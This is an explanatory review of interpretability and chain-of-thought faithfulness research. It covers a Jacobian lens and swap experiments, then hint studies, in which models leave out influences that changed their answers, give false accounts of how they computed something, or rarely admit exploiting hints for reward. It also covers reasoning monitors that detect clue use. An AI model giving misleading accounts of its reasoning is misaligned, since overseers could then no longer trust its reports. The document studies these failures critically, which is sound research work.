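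1. Run the model on an ordinary text. For a state h at one layer, calculate how much a tiny change in each of its entries would change each entry of the final states, at the same position and at all later ones. These slopes form a matrix called a Jacobian.
2. Average the matrices for that layer over positions and over 1,000 texts. Call the average J.
3. For each token w in the vocabulary, calculate the score u_w · (J h), where u_w is the row for w in the model's final matrix.

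The highest-scoring words are the ones the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In a single text, a direction might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts keeps the directions that make the word available in most contexts. This gives each token its own direction at each layer. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples.

One test prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens detects it in the middle layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the study, reproduces this result in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

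To test whether the model uses such a direction, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how much of each of two words' directions the state contains, then swap the amounts. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap removes 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 of "ant". The part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same. After the swap of "spider" and "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

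### The part of a concept that reports use

Many directions may encode a concept, and the lens picks out only some of them. To compare these with the rest, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before it replied to a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the difference as a sum of 16 lens directions with positive weights. This sum, which they call the J-space component, is the reportable part of the concept. It accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance.

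In the main comparison, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers exchanged the item it had chosen for one outside its ten likeliest answers, and counted how often the new item reached the top five:

| What they exchanged | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The reportable part of each concept | 59% |
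| The remainder | 5% |

Later layers might have rebuilt the reportable part from the remainder. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant lens amounts at their normal values, the 5% fell to zero.

An item that reached the top five was not necessarily the one the model named. The researchers also made all the changes equally large. Because the reportable part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), this enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison shows how strongly reports respond to each part, but it is weaker evidence of how much each part contributes in ordinary use.

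The method also partly guarantees this result, because it selects directions for their effect on words. A test of reasoning is less circular, because the researchers swapped an unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", rather than the answer. Across 90 such questions, the reportable part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance of a probe for the intermediate step. Swapping that part produced the answer that fitted the new step in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers held the reportable part fixed.

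### Which part an ordinary probe reads

Fitting a probe picks out whatever separates the labelled cases, whether or not the model's reports depend on it. Most of what encodes a concept lies outside the part that reports depend on, so a probe can score very well using information that hardly affects reports.

As a rough illustration of the size of the problem, suppose a probe has a d′ of 4 and the noise is the same in every direction. If 6.5% of the squared distance between the classes lies in the reportable part, that part has a d′ of 4 × √0.065, or about 1.0, and the remainder has a d′ of about 3.9. The full probe has an AUC of 0.998, but a report that made perfect use of the reportable part would have an AUC of only 0.76. If an intervention removed the reportable part, the report would fall to chance, while a probe on the remainder would still have an AUC of 0.997.

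A misplaced threshold doesn't explain the gap in this example. The gap also doesn't show that the model withholds an answer it has worked out, since the remainder may serve some other purpose or none. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by splitting a probe's direction in the same way and scoring each part separately. If only the remainder separates the classes, the probe has found something that probably can't affect the model's reports.

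### Naming French while writing Spanish

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for tasks that use the same information without the reportable part. They gave the model short passages whose language was obvious from the words but never named. At the positions of the question or instruction that went with the passage, they exchanged the lens directions for the true language and another one. This is what happened with one Spanish passage when they exchanged Spanish for French:

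| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

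The lens found the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so the swap had something to change in each, but only the first four answers changed to match it. Across all the passages, answers to the naming and lookup tasks switched to match the new language on essentially every trial, while the model's continuations of the passage and its detection of the foreign sentence hardly changed.

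With only eight passages, the true rate of switching could be as high as 37% even if none of the continuations had switched. The difference between nearly always and hardly ever is still too large to be an accident of sampling. But eight passages can't establish how well the result holds for other languages or for properties other than language.

The position of the swap also matters, because the researchers did not change the states of the passage itself, and the model can still use those states through attention as it writes. It may be able to continue in Spanish by relying on the preceding Spanish words, without using any general representation of their language.

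The last row of the table complicates the contrast between reports and other uses, because the model's answer that the passage switches language is itself a verbal report about its input, and the swap left it intact. The swap affects tasks in which the model has to name the language or use which language it is to find something else, but not everything the model says about language. The answer is informative only if the model answers no for passages without an inserted sentence.

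Gurnee and colleagues use the word "automatic" for the tasks a model can still do after the intervention, and suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't depend on the reportable part. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the claim that automatic tasks don't need the reportable part true by definition rather than a finding.

### Counting characters in a line

The second experiment used passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage, a model has to track how many characters it has written and break the line in the right place. In one example, the model continued the passage correctly although the lens found no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the line length, the lens found numbers at 20 positions and the model answered 46. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the lens found numbers at even more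 positions and the model answered F, although it never had to write a number.

The researchers then exchanged every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. The reported length changed from 46 to 65, and the first letter from F to S. The line break stayed where it was. Results were similar across eleven passages.

The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than the unchanged Spanish, because the swap exchanges amounts that the lens detects in the state. If the lens detects almost no "forty-six" while the model is continuing the text, the swap has almost nothing to exchange. It is more informative that the count was missing from the reportable part until the model was asked for it. A probe for line length could therefore succeed on a passage where the lens detects no number, and asking the model for the length would change the state being studied, as Martorell and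 Bianchi's rating questions did.

The same was true of grammatical properties. When predicting the next word of a passage, the model chose an adjective where the sentence needed one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked it for the part of speech.

### One half of a double dissociation

The language swap changes the report but not the continuation. A double dissociation would also require an intervention with the opposite effect. For example, the model might continue in French while still naming Spanish, or break its lines after 66 characters while still reporting 46. The study includes no such intervention, and neither does *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which contains invited responses by Dehaene and Naccache, by Butlin and colleagues, and by Nanda.

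*J-Space* explains the Spanish result by two routes, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning. This may well be right, but without the reverse result, in which an intervention changes the writing but not the report, this is a simple dissociation, which a single source can also explain. If the model needs a smaller shift from Spanish towards French to name French than to write it, a moderate swap will change the language it names but not the language it writes.

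Repeating the swap at increasing strengths would be a useful first test, since strength matters elsewhere in the study. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in various questions, the new answer ranked first on 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. If a stronger swap made the model write French as well, the two tasks might differ only in how strong a swap is needed to change the model's output.

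The same concern applies to a broader experiment. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step but barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and grammar judgements. The last three tasks may not use the reportable part, or, as with a single brain-damaged patient, they may be easier and so withstand more damage.

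An intervention that changes the line break but not the reported length might be difficult to find even if there are two routes. The line length seems to enter the reportable part from elsewhere when a question requires it, so changing the count at its origin would change both the line break and the report. A researcher would have to intervene after the routes diverge, for example by changing the count in the remainder while holding the reportable part at its normal value. Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of hold in their naming experiment. If the line break moved but the reported length did not, the result would supply the second half of the double dissociation.

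Two results in the study's appendix come close to a double dissociation. In one, the model read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, for example by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the lens direction for "France" from the earlier layers in the range where the lens works left naming largely intact, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided it. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, which impaired naming and, if anything, helped avoidance.

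The two interventions thus have opposite effects on naming and avoiding, across 63 items. But both tasks require a deliberate answer in words and involve the reportable part. The experiment therefore separates two stages in the use of a reportable concept, but it does not separate reportable information from information that the model uses automatically.

The other result does compare the two parts, but the researchers obtained it by changing the prompt. When they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for the programming language, with its reportable part removed, stayed close to its baseline. Conversely, a sentence that really was in the past tense raised a similar probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens ranking.

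This shows that either part can change while the other hardly changes. However, both measures are readings of internal states, and changing the prompt can alter many things at once. A dissociation between behaviours would also require evidence that the model's report follows one reading and its continuation follows the other.

### Comparisons with the human brain

According to global workspace theory, the theory behind the study, most processing in the brain takes place in specialised systems, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace from which many of these systems can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe swapping the contents of the workspace as something neuroscientists dream of doing. They see a close parallel to the theory in the language model, where the reportable part of its internal states is used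 for both speech and deliberate reasoning while routine tasks continue without it. They also mention visual illusions that distort what people say about an object without necessarily distorting how they reach for it.

They also list substantial differences. Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own neurons with long-range connections, and feedback loops that sustain its contents. The lens directions share units with everything else in the model, and information passes through the layers only once per token. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

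Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold that becoming conscious of something is simply its entry into the workspace. Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, consider the findings important evidence but remain very uncertain about experience. The question about reports doesn't depend on who is right, because the swaps test only what a model can use to answer.

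Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that people tend to merge when they use the word "workspace". They think the study strongly supports the weakest claim, that some representations are available for report and reasoning. They find the evidence suggestive but incomplete for a stronger claim, that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The study doesn't establish the strongest claim, which adds the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive the same information.

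They also note that the directions the lens finds may only approximate the representations the model really uses in this way. If so, the 93% of a concept outside the reportable part may include some content that the model could report but the lens can't identify. This is less of a concern for the concepts tested in the experiment that held the lens amounts fixed, because the remainder had no effect on naming them. That experiment provides little evidence about concepts that don't correspond to a single word.

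### Replication and the limits of the lens

Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, although individual results vary. Swapping lens directions changed the model's reports in the expected way, but only weakly. The multilingual experiments succeeded, but those on rhyme and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was less capable.

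The questions with an unspoken intermediate step gave a less clear result. Swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions, so changing one partly changes the other. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Claude and found that swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda does not list the Spanish and French experiment, which is the main evidence for the contrast between report and continuation.

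Nanda also warns that errors in the lens directions probably do more harm in interventions than in readings. A slightly wrong direction will still rank the right word near the top of a list. But when a researcher adds that direction to a state, the error is added too, and removing it leaves some of the intended concept in the state.

The lens is also limited because it has only one direction per token, and many words consist of several tokens. "Blackmail", for instance, shows up only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative for about 12,700 common words by averaging the states that precede each word in passages written to lead up to it. With this version, they could exchange Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they couldn't do with the first tokens of the two names. But the alternative sometimes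 shows the final answer without the intermediate steps.

A swap with no effect is ambiguous. Exchanging countries at normal strength changed 42 of 48 answers, but exchanging numbers changed none of 48. The model may work out relations between small numbers outside the reportable part of its internal state, or the lens directions for number words may not capture the representation it uses. The language experiment is less ambiguous because the swap that left the continuation unchanged did change which language the model named.

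The swaps also create states that ordinary text may never produce. A model reading a Spanish passage doesn't normally have "French" where "Spanish" should be, and how it resolves the contradiction may depend on the task. It might rely on the altered states to name the language and on the passage's words to continue the text, even if both tasks normally use the same information. Adding a random direction of the same size would not control for this, because it would not create a contradiction. A better control would use the model's own mistakes. For example, if it misidentified a Galician passage as Portuguese, with "Portuguese" prominent in the lens, but continued in good Galician, the same separation would have occurred without any intervention.

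## When stated reasoning is unfaithful

A researcher can check a model's report about the content of a text, such as "The passage is in Spanish," by reading the text. The swaps of "Spanish" for "French" in Claude changed reports of this kind. When a model says "I chose B because the second premise rules out A," it is reporting the cause of its answer, and checking that requires finding out what it would have answered without the supposed cause. The faithfulness of stated reasoning depends on whether what it implies about causes is true, which a probe that recovers content can't establish on its own.

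### Registering a hint and following it

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option, such as an expert's opinion. They kept only the responses whose stated reasoning never mentioned the hint, and trained a probe to recover the hinted option from the internal state at the end of the reasoning. In a Qwen and a Gemma model, the probe was right more than 86% of the time, compared with 20–25% for guessing. It also did well when the model had ignored the hint, which means the model encoded the hint even when it didn't change the answer.

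The probe's accuracy also depended on where in the reasoning it was applied. For Qwen, on one set of questions, the probe was 99% accurate at the start, close to chance in the middle and 95% accurate at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Part of the late rise may simply come from the probe detecting the coming answer, which is the hinted option when the model follows the hint.

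*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the words that a model's internal states encode with the words of its stated reasoning at each stage. In one example from TruthfulQA, the two changed in more similar ways when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. A mismatch may therefore be a useful warning sign of unfaithful reasoning. But stated reasoning can match the content of the internal states and still misdescribe which part of that content decided the answer.

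### People's reasons for their choices

People can also perceive something well without knowing how it affected their choice. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. They could see where each pair lay, so they would have passed a test of whether they knew its position. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain a choice by inferring a plausible cause.

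In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed a more extreme failure called choice blindness. Participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained their choice anyway, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Those features were in the photograph they were holding, but they can't have been why they chose the other one.

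*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59. The model gives the correct sum but wrongly says that it got there by carrying digits. A probe for the sum would match the model's answer without showing how the model computed it. The model probably draws its explanation from the many texts that teach people to carry digits, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers relied on common ideas about why people buy stockings.

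### Omission, false causes, late disclosure and a high bar

Suppose that a prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and that this opinion changes a model's answer from A to B. The stated reasoning can go wrong in several ways:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitting a cause | The text gives reasons for B that did play some part, but leaves out the professor. |
| Naming a false cause | The text attributes the answer to a process of elimination that had no effect on it. |
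| Disclosing late | The text weighs all four options at length and credits the professor only at the end, although the answer was settled at the start. |
| A high bar for mentioning | The model registers the professor's influence, but not strongly enough to pass its threshold for mentioning it. |

A model's stated reasoning may omit a factor because the model has a high threshold for mentioning it. Since an omission can have other causes, the text alone can't show whether a high threshold is the reason, though asking more directly or asking several times might.

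There are good reasons to expect stated reasoning to omit some of what influences a model's answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why stated reasoning would mention anything at all. Training for accuracy favours writing down intermediate results that the model can't compute in one pass. A hint that a professor chose B is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to write it down. Training on human preferences may also penalise admissions, such as having relied on a stereotype.

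How readily a model acknowledges an influence also seems to depend on the kind of influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, a large open model trained to reason at length, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A harmful hint gives the model something to discuss because it conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, while a helpful one may go unmentioned because it leads to the same answer as the other steps.

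### Reasoning after the answer is predictable

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied late disclosure in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict each model's eventual answer from successive points in its reasoning, using three methods:

1. A probe used the internal states up to that point. Ordinary linear probes on single states did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that learns how much weight to give each position.
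2. A forced answer came from the model itself, after the researchers cut off its reasoning and told it to choose an option.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had settled on, or replied that it had not settled on one.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, well before the reader could name the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

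Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference as a performativity rate. They divide the reasoning into short stretches, calculate how quickly each method's accuracy rises, and take the average difference between the reader and one of the other methods:

| | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder questions | 0.012 | 0.010 |
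| GPT-OSS, easier questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder questions | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the methods improve at about the same speed. They can still differ in accuracy, since a reader who stayed 50 points behind the probe throughout would also produce a rate of zero. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 on harder questions therefore shows that new information about the answer became available in the text roughly as fast as in the internal states. GPT-OSS's rate on harder questions was still about half its rate on easier ones, so the gap in speed persisted in that model.

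In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the answers to easy questions were harder to predict at the start, presumably because the questions were less easy for those models.

A forced answer is a verbal report, so these results show that the model can report its early belief on request, even though it has not yet done so in the text. The blindsight patient GY, by contrast, denied seeing stimuli even when experimenters asked him directly. The request may alter the model's state, as Martorell and Bianchi's rating questions did, and the model may settle on an answer only because it has to give one. But the forced answers to easy questions usually matched what the model later wrote without interruption, so the request can't have produced a wholly different belief.

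The word "theater" suggests pretence, which fits some cases better than others. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident of the eventual answer before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe also reached 90% confidence in one option, but that option was wrong, and the model changed its answer after its reasoning turned up a difference between versions of the language.

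Checking an answer that is probably right isn't dishonest, even though most checks will change nothing. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning on the easier questions as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, they used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. This suggests that most of the text they cut was unnecessary for the answer, though some of it did affect accuracy.

Expressions of doubt, such as reconsidering or going back a step, were also partly informative. They appeared in 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses and 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Treating each step as a trial gives a d′ of about 0.36, so a single expression of doubt is weak evidence that the model is unsure. These expressions also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

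### Whether the answer depends on the steps

How early a probe can predict a model's answer does not show whether the answer depends on the later reasoning steps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) therefore treats probe results alone as evidence about timing, and requires an intervention before drawing conclusions about causes.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, intervened on the text. They put an error into one step, removed everything after it, and measured the change in the margin L between the correct answer and its strongest competitor:

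percentage loss = 100 × (L_intact − L_corrupted) / |L_intact|

When their reasoning was spoiled, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost more than 96% of their margin on school arithmetic problems. A Gemma model was 99% accurate on a set of logic problems, but its margin grew by an average of 52.5% when its reasoning was spoiled. Gemma's steps were presented as a derivation, but its answer didn't depend on them. If the text implies that the answer came from those steps, that implication is false, and a reader who checked only the logic would not notice.

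Removing the later steps makes the positive results harder to interpret, because the missing text, rather than the error, may cause part of the loss. The loss was largest for errors about 70–85% of the way through the reasoning, and steps after that point had little effect or a negative one. A single response can therefore contain steps that produce the answer, followed by steps that don't help produce it.

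### Hints that change the answer

Most evidence about omitted causes comes from experiments with hints. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature, and found that the feature affected the answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. Later researchers usually ask a question with and without a hint, select the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

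*Inference-Time-Compute: More Faithful? A Research Note* reports that models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints more often than older models, whose rates were often close to 0%. They still leave many hints unmentioned. Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

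Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, excluding hints that only reordered the options. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

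DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate in Young's study was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. But Young used more explicit hints and a different standard for acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime, so comparing the two rates can't establish whether it became more candid.

The final answer omits more than the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint:

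| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS used such words in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. If these words refer to the hint, a lack of access can't explain why the answers omit it, because the model had already written about it. A stricter standard for what to include in user-facing text is a better explanation. But the search terms included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning, and the reasoning texts were usually much longer than the answers. Young also ran every question without a hint, and applying the same search to those responses would show how often the words appear when there is no hint.

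### A hit rate without a false-alarm rate

The usual score in these experiments is

acknowledgement rate = cases with an acknowledgement / cases in which the hint changed the answer

If we treat "the hint influenced my answer" as the model's report, this formula measures the report's hit rate, which is how often the model credits the hint when the hint did influence its answer. The formula leaves out cases where the hint was present but made no difference, so it doesn't measure how often the model credits a hint that had no influence.

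Suppose that researchers test two models on 100 cases of each kind and count only statements that the hint was a reason for the answer:

| | Hint changed the answer | Hint made no difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 acknowledgements | 76 acknowledgements | 0.14 | −0.77 |
| Model B | 40 acknowledgements | 4 acknowledgements | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Model A scores twice as high as model B on the usual measure of faithfulness (80% against 40%), but it mentions the hint almost as often when the hint had no effect. An acknowledgement from A therefore raises the chance that the hint changed the answer only from 50% to 51% (80 of 156), compared with 91% (40 of 44) for one from B. B rarely mentions a hint that had no effect, but it also omits the hint in 60 of the 100 cases where it mattered. Training B to mention hints more freely could raise its score to 80% without making it any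 better at identifying what changed its answers.

The control has to count only claims about what caused the model's answer. If a model writes that a professor favours A and then gives its own reasons for choosing A, it has correctly reported the prompt's content. It raises a false alarm only if it says it chose A because of the professor when it would have chosen A anyway.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's categories supply such a control. They call a response motivated if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, resistant if the model kept a different answer, and aligned if the model gave the hinted answer both with and without the hint. Aligned cases are the natural place to look for false alarms, though a hint can still strengthen an answer that the model would have given anyway. Measuring how far the hint moves the logit margin would also capture this smaller influence.

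They used these groups to test probes instead of acknowledgements. At the end of the reasoning, the probes separated motivated from aligned cases better than GPT-5-nano did from the text. Before the reasoning began, probes could distinguish future motivated cases from all the others, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82 depending on the model, the questions and the kind of hint.

This looks like evidence that the models register a hint's influence and leave it out of their stated reasoning, but the groups also differ in other ways. Every option served as the hint in turn. In aligned cases the hint pointed to the answer the model would normally give, which is often right, while in motivated cases it pointed to another option, which is more often wrong. A probe could therefore separate the groups by detecting whether the hinted option was correct, without detecting any influence. It could also do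 well by detecting uncertainty, because a hint changes an uncertain answer more easily. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use.

### What counts as an acknowledgement

Even the measured rate of acknowledgement depends on the classifier. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. The same search followed by a panel of three language models found them in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone found them in 69.7%.

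The disagreement was greatest for the professor's opinion, which the panel method counted as acknowledged in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. In 883 of these cases only the panel method found an acknowledgement, and in two only Claude did. The phrase search accepts almost any reference to the professor, whereas Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Much of the gap therefore arises because the models nearly always registered and mentioned the opinion but often did not present it as their reason.

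The choice of classifier also changes which models look trustworthy. The panel method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, but Claude's judgements put it seventh. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the panel method to third under Claude. Claude's stricter standard is closer to the definition of faithfulness, but Young had no human labels to check whether Claude applied it correctly.

High agreement with people would not be enough either. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that their judge agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time. Yet only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the responses contained an acknowledgement, so a judge that always answered "none" would have agreed with the annotations 84% of the time.

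### Faithful without naming the hint

Zaman and Srivastava mainly object that hint experiments treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A written explanation has to compress a computation spread over many parts of the model, so it always leaves something out. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify all the causally important factors, and a hint that changes the answer is clearly one of them. Under a looser definition, an explanation is faithful if the factors it mentions contributed to the answer.

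To test for such a contribution, Zaman and Srivastava took responses that didn't acknowledge the hint and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. They then separated the hint's effect into two parts. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer for question x followed by reasoning c, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it:

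direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

For example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without any hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Giving the reasoning written with the hint to a model that hasn't seen the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30.

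When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero in all three of the smaller models on all three sets of questions, so the text affected the answer even though it didn't acknowledge the hint. But this would also be expected if the text were an effective rationalisation. The professor's opinion leads the model to write an argument for B that doesn't mention the opinion, and the argument then makes B more likely.

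Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each response many times and calculated the chance of at least one acknowledgement in k attempts. This chance approached 0.9 at 16 attempts for a small Gemma model when the hint was the professor's opinion. It hardly rose in the smaller models when hints were hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. They argue that the steady rise points to incomplete reports and would not occur if acknowledgements came at random. But random acknowledgements would also produce a rise. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of an acknowledgement, the chance of at least one in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A 0.2% chance per attempt would give only 0.03, so different base rates could explain both curves.

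The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, though it usually doesn't. A high threshold for mentioning an influence, with some random variation, would produce this pattern. For the metadata and the black squares, the threshold may be too high for any of 16 attempts to pass, or the process that writes the reasoning may have no access to the influence. Asking more direct questions would test this better than running more attempts.

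### Informative though incomplete

A reader can detect a hint's influence even if the model doesn't admit to using the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats stated reasoning as a scratchpad rather than an account of the model's thinking. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar proposal by Levy and colleagues, who regard the text as a part of the model's computation that is outside the model. On this view, the text should be most revealing when the model needs it to do the task.

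METR tested whether models' written reasoning reveals their use of clues. It gave them mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the letters in a phrase and adding 4,002. The answers were whole numbers that a model could hardly guess, so a correct answer meant that it had used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't work out without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

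This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. METR gives an invented example of a model that says the numbers in the clue came from a dream and then calculates with them correctly. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are visible, even though the model gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even with difficult clues. METR had also written an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. This prompt may have affected how openly the models wrote about the clues.

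METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem and the stated reasoning, without seeing any clue, and judge whether the solver had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without, which gives a d′ of about 4.2. Detection stayed at about 99% even for the simplest clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge. The stated reasoning can therefore contain ample evidence that a model used a clue, even when the model doesn't acknowledge it.

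However, the runs with a clue used harder problems, which the solver had always failed, while the runs without one used problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts. Since o3 was given the problem, it might have flagged a clue whenever a model solved something that looked too hard for that model. Matching the problems for difficulty would show how much of the detector's success came from the reasoning.
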